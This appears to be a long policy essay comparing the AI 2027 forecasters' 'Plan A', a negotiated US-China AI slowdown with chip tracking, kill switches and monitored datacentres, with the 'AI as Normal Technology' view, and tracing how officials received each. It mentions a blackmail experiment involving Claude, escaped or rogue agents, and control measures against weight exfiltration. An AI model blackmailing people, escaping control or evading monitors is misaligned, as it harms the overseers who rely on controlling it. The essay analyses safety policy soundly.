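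3. **Find existing chips.** Most are in datacentres too large to hide. Sales records lead to many of the others, and the authors expect to trace 98.5 percent in total.
4. **Gather the chips in inspected datacentres.** Each side's auditors check the other's sites with monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to develop.
5. **Publish the research.** Companies disclose their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Customers' conversations stay private.
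6. **Raise a shared ceiling.** From the early 2030s, both countries let AI become more capable at the same agreed rate. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.
7. **Make the progress reversible.** Each country holds kill switches for computing power that the other has added since the deal, as 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains. If the deal collapses, both can destroy it.
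8. **Stop at the level of top human experts.** In the mid-2030s, companies set millions or billions of such AIs to work on alignment, inside guarded datacentres. Outgoing connections are so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour.
9. **Hand over some powers.** Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, the AIs get the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Elected or other human leaders still make everyday policy.

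The eighth step relies mainly on control, as Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer, but it stops at the highest level at which the forecasters still trust control.

They chose 2040 because they doubt that the deal could last much longer. Arms treaties tend to collapse, and a country might hide the untraced 1.5 percent of its chips. They calculate that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university could train a dangerous model, inspectors could not find every project.

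Plan A accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's point that restrictions on AI wear out, but they disagree about whether this takes months or more than a decade, partly because they have different restrictions in mind. The few months Kapoor and Narayanan cite are the gap between the best models and widely available ones while companies keep racing. Plan A would slow the leading companies themselves by controlling chips, which are physical objects made in a handful of factories. Controlling chips is closer to controlling enriched uranium than Kapoor and Narayanan allow, at least until training becomes cheap.

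### What it would cost

The equipment would be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion. After that, monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new datacentre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion one. But the companies would lose their research secrets, and two rival governments would gain a great deal of power over who may use advanced chips.

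Even with the slowdown, the economy in the scenario changes faster than any in history. It grows by about 85 percent in one year in the early 2030s, and countries then limit growth to one doubling a year. Only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. By Alexander's account, a "citizen's dividend" supports everyone else, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035. AI at the level of top experts causes these upheavals, not the delay, but governments would have chosen to let AI reach that level.

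Kokotajlo estimated that even if governments adopt Plan A, there is about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He described this as playing Russian roulette with everyone, but he thinks every alternative is worse. The plan's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

The deal may also come too late. The scenario's governments reach it in 2029, but in July 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, so the deal would more likely than not come after the automation it is supposed to prevent. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and invite China to match it, since Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. He also supports smaller steps, including a limit on research computing. For example, companies could be required to use 80 percent of their computing power to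 serve customers.

### Criticisms of Plan A

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises what I think is the most serious problem. The deal holds software back from about 2030 but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, an intelligence explosion would be much faster than the one the deal had prevented. Kokotajlo accepts the danger and offers the kill switches as his answer, but they would have to work almost perfectly. To get back to the original level, the two countries would have to destroy 99 percent of all computing power in 2033 and 99.99 percent in 2040. If they missed 1 percent in 2040, they would still have 100 times as much as when they began.

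A critique called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the openness about research but objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. Inspectors could see what everyone was doing, but the plan doesn't specify who would decide when to raise the ceiling or what to do if the two governments disagreed. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the openness as the main way the rules would get decided. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox's podcast that he imagines something like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. Both replies explain how the two governments would stay informed and keep talking, but not what would happen if they couldn't agree.

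Other critics doubt the politics. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement wrote that the scenario assumes politicians will see AI and China as a single problem, and that it leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies. Many people have objected that a US-Chinese deal is too unlikely. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* answers "Not with that attitude" and advises finding an alternative. That reply doesn't make a deal more likely, but Kokotajlo does give both countries a selfish reason to want one. He thinks that under present conditions a country's AIs would more likely than not turn on it, whereas its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to.

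Plan A also faces technical doubts. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone asked what would happen if a secret project discovered a brainlike design that needed far less computing power, and the reply was that such sudden improvements have been rare. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the plan's authors conceded that making AIs good enough at philosophy to settle questions of value might be very difficult, and that the team should have thought about it more carefully. This matters because the final handover relies on the AIs' judgement. An independent review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, observes that the authors seem careful not to say the handover would be wise.

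Some of the criticism comes from people who want AI to advance faster and don't believe superintelligence would destroy humanity. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", since people have to avoid AI's risks if they want its benefits.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have published a response to Plan A. Their May essay predates both the plan and the September call by Anthropic's chief executive for companies to pace AI development. But the essay gives three signs of an "extraordinary" intervention, which they think needs a stronger justification. The first is restricting activity before the harm has happened, which Plan A clearly does. The second is burdening people who aren't responsible for the harm. This applies less to AI companies here than in cases of misuse, since a misaligned model would be their own product, but it applies to everyone else who needs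 chips. The third is bypassing the normal process of government. A treaty that a legislature had approved wouldn't do that, but a deal that two presidents made in a crisis might.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably like some parts of Plan A. It would open up research and let many companies compete, both of which they want. It would restrict chips and the most advanced capabilities, but it would spread knowledge of how to build AI more widely than the companies do now.

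### If the other side is right

Alexander wrote that if AI is merely on track to produce some impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and Plan A doesn't much matter either way. That understates the harm the plan would do in a normal-technology world. The ceiling might do little harm, because it would have no effect while AI stayed below it. But the opening pause would delay useful products, and companies that had to publish their methods might invest less in new ones. The two governments would keep their control over chips long after the reason for it had gone. The kill switches would become dangerous once hospitals and banks depended on the datacentres, since a false alarm or a diplomatic crisis could shut down much of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against this kind of single point of failure.

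If the forecasters are right, a government that followed Narayanan and Kapoor's advice would have better email filters, safer hospital software and more information about AI companies, but no way to stop a takeoff inside one of them. Open models and competition would make an agreement to slow down harder to reach. The result could be human extinction or a permanent dictatorship, and nobody could reverse the policy afterwards. This is a strong reason for caution if the chance is a few percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this argument multiplies an enormous loss by a made-up probability, which is the kind of calculation they reject.

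Narayanan and Kapoor do advise policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But Plan A's monitoring equipment would take at least a year or so to develop. If takeoff lasts about that long, a government that waited for clear evidence before starting could easily be too late. Kokotajlo wants engineers to begin building and testing the equipment now. This would restrict nobody until a government decided to use it, so Narayanan and Kapoor could support it as part of being ready, without accepting the rest of Plan A.

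## How policymakers received the two views

Plan A and most of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations require governments to act. People have credited each essay with persuading officials, usually on weak evidence. Officials may read an essay without ever mentioning it, cite one they haven't read, or do what an essay recommends because they already intended to.

The authors' own claims about reception are mostly about readers. In their joint statement in Asterisk, they wrote that both essays had reached far more people than they expected. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the AI as Normal Technology guide that their essay had quickly become the most influential thing either of them had done. They also wrote there that they had shifted their own work from AI's present effects to its medium-term future.

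The Trump administration opposed cautious regulation before Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" was published in April 2025, and any claim of influence also has to allow for this. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a conference in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, as Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR. He also criticised European rules on technology.

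### Vance and AI 2027

Vance is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published an interview with Kokotajlo on May 15, 2025, and one with Vance about a week later. Vance told Douthat that he had read the paper but hadn't listened to the Kokotajlo interview.

Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans would end up under the power of Chinese AI.

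Vance had read AI 2027, but on jobs he sounded much more like Narayanan and Kapoor than like the scenario's forecasters. He said that people had expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, but that there were now more tellers than before, doing somewhat different work. He seemed more troubled by chatbots replacing friends and partners, particularly for teenagers.

Readers of *AI 2027* disagreed about whether Vance's answer on pausing AI was good news. Some thought the scenario had failed, because it had led him to see a pause as a way of losing to China. Others replied that Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, so it was an achievement that he hadn't dismissed a pause at once. The second reading seems fairer, but Vance might have given the same answer without reading *AI 2027*, since Douthat was the one who raised the possibility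 of a pause.

Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* was less favorable. It argues that people in tech often misunderstand economics and American public policy, and that Vance made similar mistakes. It urges people who work on policy to do more to help politicians think through what AI could do.

No public evidence connects Vance's reading to a decision. In Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he is uneasy about people treating AI as a person and about some of its uses, which sets him apart from the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation and datacentres. But these concerns are close to the worries about chatbots he had already described to Douthat, and have little to do with an AI company losing control of its own research.

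### Congress

Members of Congress began to talk seriously about AGI within three months of *AI 2027*. The clearest example is a hearing on June 25, 2025, before the House committee that deals with competition with China. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* praised the members for an awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". None of the remarks it selected mentions either essay, and several of them show where the member's concern came from:

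| Member | Concern | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi | AGI that people can't control | A clip from *The Matrix* and a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had talked of building a bunker |
| Jill Tokuda | Any country, including the United States, losing control of its AI | A witness's testimony |
| Neal Dunn | AI that turns on its developers | An experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail |
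| Nathaniel Moran | The risks of automating AI research | None given |
| Seth Moulton | Extreme military uses of AI, which he wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit | None given |

Moran's question is the closest to the plot of *AI 2027*, but it may not have come from there. AI companies had been talking publicly about automating their research, and one of the witnesses was Jack Clark of Anthropic.

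The witness Tokuda cited was Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an advocacy group, the AI Policy Network. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States is in two races with China. One is the familiar contest for economic and military advantage, in which both countries use AI as a tool. The other is a race towards superintelligence, which he described as humanity racing against time. His account is compatible with both essays' views of AI, though he named neither essay when he gave it.

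Beall asked Congress for a classified programme to test whether people could lose control of AI systems or use them as weapons. He would also consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent and each side could verify what the other was doing. Another witness, Thomas Mahnken, considered it difficult or impossible to predict how people would adopt AI, and warned that the United States could fail if it slowed down out of fear. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with him about prediction, though they see much less reason for countries to race.

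Krishnamoorthi announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. The forecasters share his concern, but his stated reasons did not come from them. The bill would be hard to apply because, as both camps agree, nobody knows how to align such a system or check that it is aligned.

Congress was meanwhile close to passing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A few days after the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The opponents Transformer had named that week included several Republican senators and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas. Transformer did not connect any of them with *AI 2027*.

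Short timelines also reached Congress directly from the companies. Testimony to a House judiciary subcommittee, which CSET published, quotes three chief executives on when they expected very capable AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it most likely in 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it was probably three to five years away. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, had argued that AGI would arrive by 2027 in his essay *Situational Awareness*, published ten months before the scenario. An official who mentioned 2027 could have got the date from any of these people.

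By September 2025, a hearing had considered when AGI would arrive. Defense One (2025) names Hassabis, Elon Musk and, increasingly, Chinese state media among those expecting it by 2029. A witness discussed what AGI by then might mean for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and warned that a Chinese takeover of the island would cause a global depression.

Bernie Sanders, one of the senators most concerned about AI, invited his colleagues to a briefing with experts in September 2026, according to Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*. House Democrats met that same week to discuss AI. The meetings followed public warnings by AI companies' chief executives and the attack on Hugging Face. Those events explain the timing better than an essay published 17 months earlier.

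### Claims about influence abroad

Semafor wrote that *AI 2027* "made waves across tech and politics circles around the world", but cited no politician outside the United States who had read it. Until someone names an official and a decision, such claims are best read as statements about publicity.

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, and Britain founded what became its AI Security Institute in 2023. Both decisions came before AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology were published, so neither essay could have influenced them. Officials could still use either essay to interpret rules or set priorities.

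Narayanan presented the normal-technology view at the World Bank. The argument suits a development lender because, if the benefits of AI depend on training, data and reformed organisations, a poor country can prepare for them without building a leading model. His slides are evidence that he made this kind of case to the bank, but they don't show whether the bank changed a loan or a policy as a result.

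### David Sacks and the normal-technology view

David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the administration's best-known argument against a fast takeoff. He wrote on X on August 9, 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His main evidence was that the leading models performed about equally well. He reasoned that if one company's AI had been rapidly improving itself, it would have performed much better than the others.

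Sacks described a "Goldilocks" situation in which five major American companies were competing hard and none dominated, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He acknowledged that the race could change. Fortune (2025) reports that he also thought fears of job losses were overhyped and that people would gain most by learning to use AI.

Sacks was right that the leading companies were close together, and the forecasters' own grading found them closer than predicted. But in AI 2027, AI doesn't take over AI research until 2027, so a close contest in 2025 couldn't refute the scenario. A close contest could also make the scenario's worse ending more likely. In that ending, OpenBrain keeps using a model it distrusts because DeepCent is just behind.

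The claim that Sacks adopted the phrase "normal technology" rests on an account by Kevin Roose, a co-host of Hard Fork. The August post supports only the weaker claim that Sacks shared part of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. He could have reached it on his own by comparing the models' scores, which is the evidence he gave.

Sacks believes that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars turned the public against AI, according to Roytburg (2025) in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Narayanan treats public apprehension as genuine and counts on it to stop companies from giving AI too much authority. In January 2026, Sacks warned that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor see less need for a race, and they want transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. Sacks shares their doubts about superintelligence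 but does not adopt the regulation they recommend.

The forecasters' later dates gave their opponents another argument at the end of 2025. The revision was a fair reason to trust the 2025 timelines model less, but critics who compared the new medians with the year in the title exaggerated the delay. In spring 2026, the forecasters moved their dates closer again. Critics who took the delay as evidence against a takeoff should have taken this second revision as some evidence for it.

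Kokotajlo and Kapoor appeared together at Hard Fork Live in June 2026 and discussed how people read their work selectively and quoted it to support existing views.

### Applying the view to the military

Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of "AI as Normal Technology," so anyone who wants to apply the essay to the armed forces has to supply that argument themselves. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon during the Biden administration, comes closest to doing so.

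In an interview with ChinaTalk, Horowitz rejected the search for the test result that would reveal AI to be the next nuclear weapon. He called AI "a general purpose technology, not a specific widget". He also said that military history does not support the assumption that governments adopt a technology as soon as it is invented. He feared that American companies might make the breakthroughs while their government failed to use them because of its bureaucracy, budgeting and relations with Congress, and that China might put the technology to use first even if it got it later.

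Horowitz's views closely resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's, but he had held them for years. In his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, he argued that a country's adoption of a military innovation depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. In 2018 he compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. He and the two computer scientists drew on similar histories, so their agreement is not evidence that the essay influenced the Pentagon.

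Horowitz also thinks AI researchers overlook how much autonomy weapons already have. He says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. This makes military AI look more like a continuation of existing practice. However, older weapons that follow fixed rules don't raise the forecasters' worry about an AI with its own goals.

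Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, the US Army's academy, thinks the "normal technology" frame fails for military AI. In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, he accepts that the frame may suit business, and notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves made an exception for the military. He wrote in a personal capacity, so the article gives a government employee's view, not army policy.

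Sullivan's argument is that three things which slow AI down in civilian life are weak or missing in war:

- **Incentives.** A hospital has little to gain by being first with an untested tool. A military may gain a great deal, and it has to prepare for enemies who might move first.
- **Costs.** A company pays for its own failed projects and may face lawsuits. Taxpayers pay for a failed weapon, while soldiers and civilians suffer from its mistakes.
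- **Scrutiny.** A judge notices when a chatbot invents a case. Classified records and legal privileges can keep anyone outside from learning that a military system has failed.

Sullivan's most disturbing example concerns the second of these. With AI tools, Israel's military went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, a 730-fold increase. The laws of war require weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage separately for each strike. If, hypothetically, each lawful strike killed one civilian, going from 50 strikes to 10,000 would raise the civilian deaths from 50 to 10,000, yet every strike would pass the same legal test. He stresses that outsiders don't know how accurate the Israeli systems are, but his point would hold even if they made no mistakes.

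In its AI Acceleration Strategy, the Pentagon describes moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI can lose resources. This official policy addresses the question that divides the two essays but follows neither. The AI 2027 forecasters would object to treating misalignment as the lesser risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on organisations being cautious where mistakes are serious.

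Horowitz and Sullivan disagree less than they seem to. The Pentagon has given AI tools to millions of personnel, as Sullivan says, but Narayanan and Kapoor would call this deployment, and Horowitz doubts how effectively the government will use the tools. The war in Gaza is better evidence for Sullivan, because AI changed how an army chose its targets. The US military also reportedly used Claude at the start of its operations in Iran in early 2026, less than a day after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk for restricting military use of the model.

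The dispute with Anthropic is relevant to Alexander's warning that governments would hesitate to restrain companies their armed forces depend on. In this case, the company tried to restrain the government, and the government then penalised it. Military demand can evidently weaken a company's own safeguards as well as the rules others might impose on it.

### The essays in the press

Most policy readers probably met the two essays through newspapers and magazines. The headlines on Douthat's (2025) interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, included a "Forecast for 2027" of "Total A.I. Domination" and a warning that losing your job may be the best case. Douthat asked early on when Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, would be fully operational. Kokotajlo had about an hour to explain his views, but someone who saw only the headlines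 would have mistaken the most likely year for a firm prediction and missed AI 2027's second ending, in which people keep control.

Later that month the New Yorker published *Two Paths for A.I.*, in which Joshua Rothman compared the two essays. This was useful to readers who knew only one of them. Whether AI research can accelerate itself is a question of fact, though the article's title implies that people can choose between the two paths. If the normal-technology view is right about the bottlenecks, no policy will make a fast takeoff possible.

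In September 2025, The Economist asked what would follow if AI were "just" a normal technology. The word "just" makes it easy to read "normal" as "mundane", the misunderstanding that Narayanan and Kapoor were trying to correct that month. Such headlines came soon after the disappointing release of GPT-5 and could easily persuade an official that there was little to prepare for.

Washington audiences also heard from the authors directly when Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, hosted a debate between Lifland and Kapoor. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish reports that both agreed AGI wouldn't arrive overnight but differed greatly over when it would come. dkalish adds that Narayanan and Kapoor don't necessarily reject the possibility of superintelligent models in the future, only a fast takeoff in the next few years. This summary is much fairer than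 the headlines, but it leaves out their doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. A policymaker unaware of that doubt might think the dispute is only about dates and try to settle it by picking a year in the middle.

### Plan A and the calls to slow down

In July 2026 the forecasters published Plan A, their proposal for a negotiated slowdown, but they didn't expect governments to welcome it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen". Axios described the Trump administration as having only just come round to the idea of AI safety.

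The AI Futures Project says that discussions with policymakers and national security experts informed the plan. Officials may have seen some of its ideas early, but advising on a plan doesn't commit anyone to it. Semafor reported criticism from people who want faster progress, and found the idea that world leaders would set aside their interests rather like a fairy tale. Semafor quoted no official's reaction, and no senior official seems to have endorsed or rejected the plan by name.

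A slowdown became a national political question only two months later. On September 12 Amodei called for one, and Altman and Musk supported him. By then more than 1,300 computer scientists had asked the industry to slow down and the government to step in, according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. Plan A may have helped make the idea familiar, but Sanger and Volz trace the alarm to the escaped agents, the scientists' appeal and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer.

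Trump rejected the calls. He described an AI takeover as a "HOAX" and blamed the backlash on a conspiracy by China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). When asked whether AI might lead to human extinction, he told reporters he was not concerned about that but worried about failing to "win AI". Sacks told the companies he would support their decision to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them that much. The Defense Department posted a graphic promoting "Americanism, not effective altruism", a reference to the charitable movement that provided much of AI safety's early funding.

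Trump agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people shouldn't plan around an AI takeover, but his statements don't support the normal-technology view. He thinks the country that wins the AI race will gain an enormous advantage, and he argued that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to limit AI's power, and they warn against letting national rivalry excuse weak oversight.

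Other politicians moved in the opposite direction. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working with Democrats on a bill to guard against AI's most catastrophic risks, including biological weapons. Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton urged Democrats to treat AI as a national security crisis. The Los Angeles Times links this activity to warnings from AI companies and to OpenAI's rogue agents, and doesn't mention AI 2027 or AI as Normal Technology.

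### "Super Intelligence" in official names

The Trump administration, which had dismissed the danger, soon began using the forecasters' term "super intelligence". On September 25 the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, and on September 29 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By November the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports.

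These names fit poorly with the view that superintelligence is an incoherent concept. But they are weak evidence that *AI 2027* persuaded anyone, because the companies had been using the word "superintelligence" for years. The testimony CSET published quotes Altman saying OpenAI was turning its aim "beyond AGI, to superintelligence". China's government also avoided the American name for the talks, calling them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

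The substance of the dialogue has little to do with either essay. It includes a channel for reporting AI incidents, which somewhat resembles the narrow talks Beall suggested in 2025, but it lacks the chip counts, datacentre inspections and ceiling on capabilities that a deal like Plan A would need. China was also pursuing its own approach before the summit. Semafor's article on Plan A noted that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global organisation for AI cooperation.

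The accord's use of outside auditors resembles a policy both camps support, but California lawmakers had tried in 2024 to require independent audits, before either essay appeared. The accord is also voluntary, while the joint statement calls for mandatory scrutiny of developers.

The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Until the White House releases it, neither side can cite it as support, because the public can't tell whether it treats AI as a tool that companies should test before selling or as something that might become dangerous inside the laboratory.

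The renamed testing centre is supposed to be independent within the Commerce Department, but PBS News reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The forecasters want government experts who can judge AI systems for themselves, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. Officials who report to the White House may find it harder to publish results that the president doesn't want to hear.
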